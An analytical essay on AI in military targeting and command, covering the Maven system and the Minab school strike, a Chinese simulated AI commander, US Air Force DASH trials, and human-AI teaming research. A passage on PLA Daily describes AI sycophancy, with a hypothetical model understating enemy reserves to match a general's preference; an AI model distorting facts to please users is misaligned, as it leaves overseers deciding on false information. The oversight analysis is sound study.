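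The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 builders had finished the walls and entrances that separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

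In the earlier clinic example, nobody in the brigade knew what the building was. At Minab, someone in American intelligence had seen that the site had changed, but nobody corrected the record that targeting staff relied on. Commanders also had more general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

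Investigators have tied the mistake to Maven mainly through what staff expected of the system. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on its AI and assumed it would flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Kahn and colleagues describe a form of automation bias called an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has given no warning. If the officials are right, these staff made this kind of error by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the site.

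Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts likewise told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. One person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that software could do some of the checking that staff had assumed it was already doing, though they do not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

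The wrong classification was in the records before Maven processed them. Without the Pentagon's report, it is harder to tell whether Maven gave the school a higher priority than a human planner would have, or whether the screen showed how old the information was. Nobody has publicly established that Claude played any part in selecting the school.

Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets through the process faster than people could validate them. This is plausible, but speed cannot be the whole explanation, because a slower staff that used the same database and never saw the analyst's note might have made the same mistake. Officials blamed a combination of factors, including the order for an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and cuts to the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people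 to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Such reviews, which included mapping where civilians were, had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. The 2018 image was commercially available, and an analyst who opened it would have had good reason to stop the nomination. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their report does not bind courts.

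The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior Pentagon officials intend to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Bills in both houses of Congress would require its release. Until the report is released, outsiders cannot check whether anyone approved the school as a target with the old information in front of them, or whether each person assumed an earlier step had dealt with it.

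### Wider use in the American forces and NATO

The Minab strike has not slowed Maven's spread. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. About 5,500 marines used the system in the month before an August training summit, and an agreement that took effect on 1 October extended access to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. If one system holds the reports, the targets and the map, officers will find it harder to check any of them against a source outside it.

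NATO has bought the system too, according to AI Directory, an AI news summary site that cites The Verge. Some NATO members had already joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and security clearance, so allies can more easily share a map without sharing all the intelligence behind it. An officer may therefore have to approve a target without seeing all the intelligence. NATO's principles for military AI require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but do not specify what an officer must be able to see before approving a strike.

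### Whether approval is still a decision

The military's main answer to its critics is that software removes drudgery and leaves judgment to people. Cukor's figures make this a serious argument. Suppose a team takes 100 hours to prepare a set of targets, with 97 spent gathering data and three analysing it. If Maven cuts the gathering to seven hours, the team can prepare the set in ten hours without giving any target less thought. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

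The team could also use the 90 hours it has saved to examine the same targets far more carefully. Or its commander could demand ten times as many targets. Each target would then get no more thought than before, and the lawyers and approving officers would have ten times as much to review. In February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the Pentagon had already cut most of the staff who might have used the extra time to look for civilians.

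How much an approval means also depends on the work done before it. An officer who clears 60 nominations in an hour has an average of one minute for each. That is enough to decide on a strike if analysts have confirmed the target with fresh images, a lawyer has reviewed it, and the officer can see that they did so. The officer is then deciding whether to rely on the staff, as commanders always have. But if the officer expected the analysts to catch old intelligence, and the analysts expected the software to, all 60 approvals can go through without anyone having checked the targets, and an outside observer would see no difference.

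Critics such as Peter Layton, whose work The Cove summarises, think the software also changes how people judge. He argues that AI gives more weight to what it can count, and encourages officers to act and to trust the machine. The software can easily display a launcher's distance and the time needed to hit it, but it can't easily display doubts about whether a building is still military. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises showed that people can resist this effect when they switched off faulty algorithms. However, they could see the accuracy fall, and an old database entry may not look wrong.

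Some in the military expect approval to matter less. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps after Kurilla and now leads American land forces in Europe, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated" in the end. If he is right, an officer who now has a minute for each target would instead have to set the conditions for strikes in advance, and the quality of the data would matter even more.

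A few figures would help settle how much American officers now decide, such as how many nominations they reject, how long they spend on each and how often their rejections turn out to be right. The Pentagon could collect these from Maven's records. A high rejection rate would not prove that the approvals were sound, but if officers almost never rejected anything, the Pentagon would need to show that earlier checks had removed the bad targets.

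The Cove proposes a more immediate remedy for commanders under time pressure. The operator would read out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence and the source of the data, and the commander would have to acknowledge each item aloud before authorising the strike. A second officer would also have to agree to riskier strikes. The proposal includes warning flags for data of unknown origin, data from allies and recently updated models. None of these would necessarily have stopped the Minab strike, because the classification came from the Americans' own database. The readout would also have needed to include the date when someone last checked what the building was.

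## The Chinese AI commander used in war games

With Lavender and Maven, a person still had to approve each strike, even if the review was brief. Researchers at a Chinese military college have designed a program that acts as the most senior commander in a computer war game and makes decisions without needing anyone's approval. It commands only simulated forces.

The program became known abroad through the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. In June 2024 its reporter Chen wrote in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing had created the program at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. According to the article, the program had "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large war games involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

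*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) proposes a "virtual commander" for simulations of a joint campaign that run without people. The abstract covers how the program should think, act and fit into a simulation, but it mentions no completed game, opponent or result. It therefore confirms the design, but the claim that the program was learning fast from one virtual war after another rests on the newspaper. Chen says the paper appeared in May 2024, while the library record gives February 2025. Early online publication might explain the gap.

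Such stories warrant some caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that an earlier article in the same newspaper, also about a Chinese military AI paper, relied on an unfounded link between the research and commercial language models. Chen's article has a firmer basis, since the abstract of the paper it covers describes a virtual commander.

### How the program imitates a general

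The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for possible conflicts over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Simulating a whole campaign usually requires human commanders who can respond to surprises, but senior commanders are few and busy. A general might have a day free for one game, while a planner may need to simulate a landing hundreds of times to estimate how often it fails. CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which reproduces Chen's article almost word for word, explains that the program can stand in for senior commanders when they are unavailable.

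Jia and colleagues based their design on a theory of "natural decision-making". Psychologists use a similar term, naturalistic decision-making, for the study of how experienced people such as fire commanders decide under pressure. They often recognise a familiar kind of situation and take the first workable plan without comparing every alternative. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for similar situations and accepts a satisfactory plan. Suppose a storm closes a port halfway through a simulated landing. The program might retrieve a case in which a force lost its main port, adapt the plan that worked there and send it to the simulated units. Because people forget, the team limited the size of the memory, and the program discards some of its knowledge when this memory is full.

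The team gave the program the temperament of a calm, experienced strategist, but users can adjust this. Chen illustrates the range of possible styles with two Chinese generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* claims that the program mimics such generals, which Chen's article does not say. Adjusting the temperament could show planners when a plan depends heavily on who is in charge, for example if it succeeds under a bold commander but fails under a cautious one.

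Wilcox and Metcalf's objection about situations without precedent applies to a commander that works from remembered cases. Its cases may also be a poor guide to modern war. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) points out that the PLA has not fought a major conflict since 1979 and has turned to AI war games as a substitute for experience. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, better simulations would also supply training data for a planned "command brain". A virtual commander that fought those simulated battles badly could pass its mistakes on to the command brain.

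Jia's program was not the first of its kind, despite Chen's headline. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* describes Prophet 1.0, a Chinese Academy of Sciences system that played without human help and beat human teams seven to one at a forum at the same university in September 2017. Prophet was the opponent in those games, whereas Jia's program takes the place of a missing general.

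### Final decisions that bind nobody

In the simulation, the program identifies new threats, draws up plans and changes them when a battle goes badly, all without human approval. It acts as the highest-level commander, which Jia's team describes as the "sole core decision-making entity" for the operation, so its decisions are final in the game.

These decisions are not orders, because a simulated brigade has no duty to obey them. It can misunderstand its instructions, lose faith in the plan or refuse to shell a clinic only if a programmer has written that possibility into the game. The program is not directing a minotaur team, because the team contains no people. Its results could help show whether a machine can produce workable campaign plans, but they provide very little evidence about whether soldiers would or should follow such plans.

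An American exercise comes closer to testing that. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports that the US Army's Command and General Staff College used large language models to play a higher headquarters in a final course exercise. Students in such an exercise are real people, but any duty to follow the simulated headquarters comes from the college.

The Chinese program could influence real orders indirectly. Suppose it wins 80 of 100 simulated landings with one plan and 40 of 100 with another. A general who chose the first plan would still give the order, but mainly because of the program's results. The general would need to know which cases were in the program's memory, what temperament its users had chosen for it and how the simulation determined the winner.

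### Chinese writers on who should decide

Chinese officers treat command as an academic discipline. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, found that they had studied American and Russian ideas closely but wanted approaches suited to China's conditions. In their published views on AI, they mostly leave the final decision to a person.

The best evidence comes from Lim's search of more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point stayed fairly steady, rising from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

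The newspaper's main argument, which would be familiar to Western officers, is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war, so AI may sort information and suggest options but must leave the choice to the commander. Commanders may give machines limited autonomy as long as they can step in. Lim warns that nothing appears in the paper without official approval, so his counts show the PLA's public position but not what its officers believe. His keyword search also measures how often a phrase appears, which is a rough guide to what each article argues.

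Other Chinese writers propose a larger role for the software. They suggest using AI to predict whether a commander's chosen action will succeed and to recommend changes if it is risky, according to a summary of their articles by NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the American National Defense University.

*Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian article from August 2026 that appears to draw on Bloomberg, describes two essays in the journal China Military Science. In one, a Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's assurances, although the press summary does not make clear which decisions he meant. The other essay proposes that people and machines decide together,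 with software helping commanders process information and develop plans.

PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues that AI has made the battlefield easier to see but has left uncertainty hidden in every link of the chain of command. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper also described models altering facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat". Such distortion weakens the assurance that a human decides. If a general favours an early landing and the software understates the enemy's reserves to match his preference, he still makes the final decision, but on false information.

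### The Party's claim to command

Chen gives a political reason for keeping the virtual commander in the laboratory. He writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. He cites no specific law, only the principle that "The Party commands the gun", under which only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. The researchers' abstract suggests a more ordinary reason, which is that they designed the program as part of a simulation and proposed no use for it outside one.

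The principle still makes a machine commander harder to accept in China. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes the commission's Joint Command Center, led by Xi Jinping, as the highest combat command institution in the PLA. Lower down, a unit's commander and its political officer are equals who share responsibility for issuing orders, according to Air University's *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*. American doctrine, by contrast, gives command to an individual. If software replaced a Chinese commander, the political officer would share responsibility with something the Party could neither discipline nor put on trial. As Wirth (2025) explains in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, the demand for loyalty to the Party runs through the PLA's whole culture, so this would be a serious change.

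But Party control can also be an argument for using AI. NBR suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could use AI-enabled command to get around possible disloyalty. A program has no faction or patron, and its owners can adjust its temperament more easily than a general's. The principle clearly rules out a machine that commands in its own right, but it may not rule out one that Xi uses to bypass his generals and direct units himself. The Party would then depend on the engineers who maintain the system, and Party officials might struggle to check their work.

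Recent purges make this more than a theoretical possibility. In January 2026 China announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim writes that only two of the commission's seven members remain, Xi and a career discipline inspector. He also summarises a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, which draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests and argues that China's leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy but weaker evidence of why its leaders want it, and they cannot show that the systems work.

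Lim doubts that the software could compensate for the missing officers, because the purges may corrupt its data. If a frightened brigade commander reports that 90 of his 100 vehicles are ready when only 60 are, a planning program that relies on his report will send 90 across a river. A program that counts vehicles in satellite images would be less vulnerable to false reports. PLA Daily discusses fabricated data and the quality of AI training data, but Lim found no article connecting military AI to false reports caused by the purges. He accepts that its writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

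Party control also comes up surprisingly rarely in the newspaper's defence of human command. Articles that refer to commanders and the battlefield outnumber those that refer to the Party by well over 20 to one. Officers may find it safer to defend their authority in professional terms, so the ratio does not show that they consider Party control unimportant.

### Later planning tools

Chinese leaders want more military AI. In July 2026 Xi told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). Published research gives some idea of what this might include, but a paper describing a system does not show that any unit uses it.

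In *Application Mode Research on Hybrid Intelligence Wargame*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many games. They concluded that it could play an enemy force only in tactical training, because decisions about a whole campaign were too complex for it. They therefore proposed war games that combine trained models with human judgment. Jia's program relies on stored cases, so their criticism does not directly apply to it.

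Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a language model for command and control, described in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*. When asked how a commander reaches a decision, it lists steps such as analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. The model can therefore reproduce some basic doctrine, but this does not show that it could choose a plan in battle.

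The most striking claims come from press reports. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian article relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a "digital chief of staff" from China's National University of Defence Technology. The researchers compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years of service, in a simulated amphibious assault. It reportedly helped the command team act 43 per cent faster and recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy despite jamming. The accuracy figure measures recall, not the quality of the program's decisions, and five experts are too few to establish that it outperforms commanders in general.

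The program mainly works out what a commander still needs to know. In the simulation, it detected that information about the enemy's reserves was missing and recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them. This is staff work, and a commander could turn the recommendation down. The article also says the PLA has reportedly integrated the system into battalion command, but gives no confirming evidence.

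The Chinese arms company Norinco divided the work between people and software differently in a sales video for a strike system it showed at the Zhuhai air show. Software did almost everything except give the command to fire (Defense One, 2025). The video shows what Norinco wanted buyers to see, and doesn't prove that the system works that way in the field.

The digital chief of staff draws on a commander's past decisions, and its developers acknowledge that it has little data to use when the commander is new. Lim cites an estimate that officers hold nearly half of the PLA's key leadership posts on an interim basis. If the PLA used such a tool at that level, many of its users might have almost no record in the job for it to learn from.

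## The US Air Force's trials of AI beside battle managers

The US Air Force has released more results from tests of planning software with real officers than Chinese researchers, who have published few. Since April 2025 it has run trials in Las Vegas in which air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from screens, solve similar problems with and without AI. The Air Force calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In May 2026 it held a larger version, MASH, which linked several decisions together.

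The software in these trials has no authority over anyone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts reports, recommendations and plans, not an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. The trials are still relevant to the question of authority, because a person choosing among software-written plans may have less choice than it seems.

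### Building a tool in two weeks

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the first three DASH trials covered one of them. Programmers from several companies and from the Air Force came to an unclassified office, watched crews work without AI, and wrote a small program to help with that decision. They often sat next to the battle managers during simulations, heard what was wrong with the program, and revised it. Each trial took about two weeks.

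At DASH 1, in April 2025, four company teams and one Air Force team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The crews had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new programs. An official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the programs. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

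The software probably benefited a little because the crews used it second, after practising on a similar scenario. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, but the Air Force could have measured its effect by having half the crews start with the AI.

### Fast plans with subtle errors

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested AI tools for choosing a weapon system to use against an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single task might need weapons on two aircraft, plus a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. The software gave the crew a ranked list of options for each task, often with reasons.

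Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the trials, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. (Claude has no connection with the language model of the same name in Maven.) Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said recommendations came 16 times faster, so the two officers may have been timing different things.

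Neither figure measures how much time a headquarters would save. If a battle manager spent five minutes checking the ten plans, the whole process would take just over five minutes instead of 16, which is still about three times faster.

The checking matters because, as Claude acknowledged, some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan can look sound, with the right target, an available aircraft and enough fuel. To reject it, the battle manager has to know how the sensor works and think to check the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include such factors, but he said a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

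According to the official release, the software was as accurate as people. This is compatible with Claude's account, since people also make mistakes, though perhaps different ones from the software's. Some of the battle managers were also poorly placed to catch the software's errors. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and space systems, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He saw this as a reason to want the software, which might suggest a satellite when he would have thought only of a reconnaissance aircraft that would have to fly into danger. But his lack of training would also make it harder for him to notice if the satellite was the wrong choice.

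A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90, so at least two thirds of its invalid recommendations had the same cause. Developers can fix a fault like that quickly once someone finds it, but a battle manager who compares several options from the list may miss it, because every option could contain the same mistake.

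### Three hundred options for each problem

Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. If the crew divided the hour equally, it would have three minutes per problem, enough to read 18 of the 300 options but not to compare them or check the weather.

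The software ranks the options by how well they fit the commander's intent and the current situation, so in practice nobody would read the whole list. A battle manager might look at the top five and choose one. He is free to pick any of the 300, but the ranking has effectively ruled out 295 before he starts. If only 70 per cent of the options are valid, about 90 are invalid, and he relies on the ranking to keep those out of the top five.

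On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, this is level 3, where the computer helps to determine the options and suggests one. A longer list reduces the person's share of the decision, though the level stays the same. He can examine all of three options and disagree with their ranking, but if there are 300 he can disagree only about the few he has time to read.

In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund gives a good argument for generating so many plans. His example is a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own need for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. Software can work through many combinations and keep them available as the situation develops. If the only tanker has to turn back, the crew can ask for a plan that does not need it and get one in seconds.

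Nobody has to read all 300 plans for them to be useful, but someone has to control how the software narrows them down. A battle manager could rule out routes over a town, set a minimum fuel reserve and ask for three plans that differ substantially. Her own judgment would then determine which three she read. If the company's programmers had set those conditions two months earlier, she would have decided much less, even though she still made the final choice.

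### The best tool against people in general

DASH 3, held in September 2025, extended the trials to full courses of action, which set out the sequence of actions and the support each needs. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the Air Force judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

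Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers used unclassified approximations of real performance data, so the numbers were unfamiliar. Participants received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but often forgot or misremembered it during the test.

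The software started from the same briefing, but the company behind the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The time of under a minute does not include this work. In a war, new information would keep arriving, and somebody would have to keep preparing it.

The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how experienced planners would perform on familiar work. It may better reflect how a crew would perform in the first hours of an unexpected crisis, when a headquarters would most want help.

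The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and the official release gives no validity rates for the other tools. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 85 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. The luckiest tool would typically score about 93 per cent. Luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but a commander would need to know how the winning tool did on a second set of problems.

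DASH 3 also left open whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. The organisers could not fully simulate weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tested whether a plan could cope with a delay, but not whether the software accounted for which sensors work in cloud. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

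### Linking three decisions at MASH

MASH combined the decisions from the first three trials. One program identified possible actions, a second matched them to weapons or other capabilities, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. Different companies built the three programs in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers and looked for weaknesses in the programs' reasoning.

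The main figure is an estimate from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said in Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in the same time. That is about ten minutes for each, which leaves much more time for human thought than the eight seconds from DASH 2. But his team had also had a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported in July that the Air Force was still analysing the data.

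When programs are linked, a mistake in the first can pass into the second and third. If each of the three programs were right 97 per cent of the time, their mistakes were independent and nobody corrected them, about 91 per cent of the final plans would be free of errors. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. With 13 programs of the same quality, one for each step, the figure would fall to 67 per cent. People could catch errors between steps, but each check would reduce the time the software saves.

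Ohlund said that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation but, like any good staff officer, must prepare options for the general. He wants computers to do that preparation and give the commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". If the software generates 300 plans and the battle manager forwards three, the general chooses from 1 per cent of them. Human staffs also discard plans before the general sees them, but the general can ask the officer why. To find out why the other 297 were discarded, the general would need software that recorded its reasons and a staff with time to read them.

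The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. While the trial was still running, software compared each crew's performance with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures from that comparison. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where it will be harder to agree on what counts as a valid plan.

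### Whether the team did better than the software

All these figures come from the Air Force or from participants in its trials, and all the fighting was simulated. The published results also omit a comparison that is very important for deciding what the human should do.

| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline for speed and errors | Number of answers, error rate | Decision time |
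| DASH 2 | Time, number of plans | Time, number and validity of plans | No overall figure |
| DASH 3 | Time, validity of plans | Time, validity of plans | No overall figure |
| MASH | One officer's estimate of time | No figure | The same officer's estimate of output |

The organisers compared crews with and without the software at DASH 2, but the headline figures describe the software's output. None of the published results gives the validity of plans made by people alone, the software alone and the two together on the same problems, so it is unclear whether the battle managers improved the software's plans, left them unchanged or made some worse.

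Suppose the best DASH 3 tool proposes one plan for each of 100 problems, and 97 are valid. A battle manager rejects two of the three bad plans but also nine good ones. She replaces all 11 with her own, and about half of those work. The team ends up with roughly 93 valid plans, four fewer than the software alone, even though she caught most of its mistakes. If she had taken the next plan on the software's list each time, and 97 per cent of those were also valid, the team would have reached about 99. But if the next plan shared the fault that made her reject the first, she would have gained nothing.

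### Evidence from civilian experiments

Scharre expected centaur teams to do better than people or machines alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

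People and AI together did much worse than AI alone when AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46). In one set of experiments, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 and the two together with 69. In classifying pictures of birds, AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

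In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement armed forces promise. If the DASH 3 figures hold up, battle managers facing unfamiliar problems are like the people reading hotel reviews, and giving them the final say could lower the quality of the plans. Experienced planners working on familiar problems might be more like the people classifying birds. The weaknesses of the DASH 3 comparison make it hard to tell which case applies.

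The type of task also matters. Combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose from a fixed set of answers (g = −0.27). They seemed to show a gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Choosing a weapon from a ranked list resembles the first kind of task, and developing a course of action is closer to the second.

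These experiments involved doctors, students and paid online workers, not officers, and their results varied widely. There are also reasons besides accuracy to keep a person in charge. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that doing better than people working alone can be the right goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A commander must be accountable for a strike, so an army might reasonably accept a slightly lower score from a human-AI team than from AI alone. But it should know how much lower the score is, and whether the person is making decisions or only approving the AI's.

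### Whether newer AI has changed the result

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about how people oversee AI, points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that teams were improving.

In the latest update, however, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks, so the exact values may change. The second figure rests on only 171 results because most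 experiments did not measure how the AI did alone.

In the new analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This somewhat supports the Air Force's approach of dividing command into small decisions, provided it gives each decision to whichever is better at it, the person or the AI. But the finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

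People may also need more practice than researchers usually give them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanation but not the correct answer, teams did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31). When participants saw both, teams tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain. None of the experiments deliberately varied this feedback, so it may not have caused the difference.

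The DASH 2 tools often explained their rankings, but on this evidence explanations may do little good unless crews also learn which recommendations were wrong. A simulation can show them within minutes that a missile failed because of cloud. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised experiments comparing people, AI and the combination, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The Air Force already has the crews, software and scenarios for such a test. It would need to submit some of the software's plans without human review and have them scored alongside the reviewed plans, without telling the judges which were which.

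## Designs for a staff that includes AI agents

The US Air Force gave its battle managers new software but did not reorganise the headquarters. Other proposals would rebuild the staff around AI agents, AI systems that use tools and take several steps toward a goal without a prompt for each step. A decision-support program might rank ten plans when an officer requests it, whereas an agent could detect that a bridge is down, query another agent for the fuel needed on the longer route, rewrite the plan and show it to the commander before anyone on the staff knows about the bridge.

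In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, written for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) set out three designs for a staff that includes AI agents. They argue that Napoleon would recognise today's staff sections, and that staffs have grown larger and slower as war has become more complicated. Jensen, a scholar of international relations and an Army reserve officer, adds in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much* that large headquarters are easy to hit. He cites Russia's "graveyard of command posts" in Ukraine as a warning that precision weapons can destroy a headquarters that stays in one place.

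### Three ways to divide the work

The Networked Staff keeps today's sections but makes them much smaller and gives each one an agent. A few intelligence officers work with their agent to predict what the enemy will do. That agent sends its predictions straight to the agent for artillery and missiles, which picks out places to watch, checks ammunition stocks and drafts a fire plan. People in each section review their agent's work before it reaches the commander. This keeps a human in the loop, but because the agents exchange data directly, the artillery and missile agent may have built its plan on a prediction that the intelligence officers are still reviewing.

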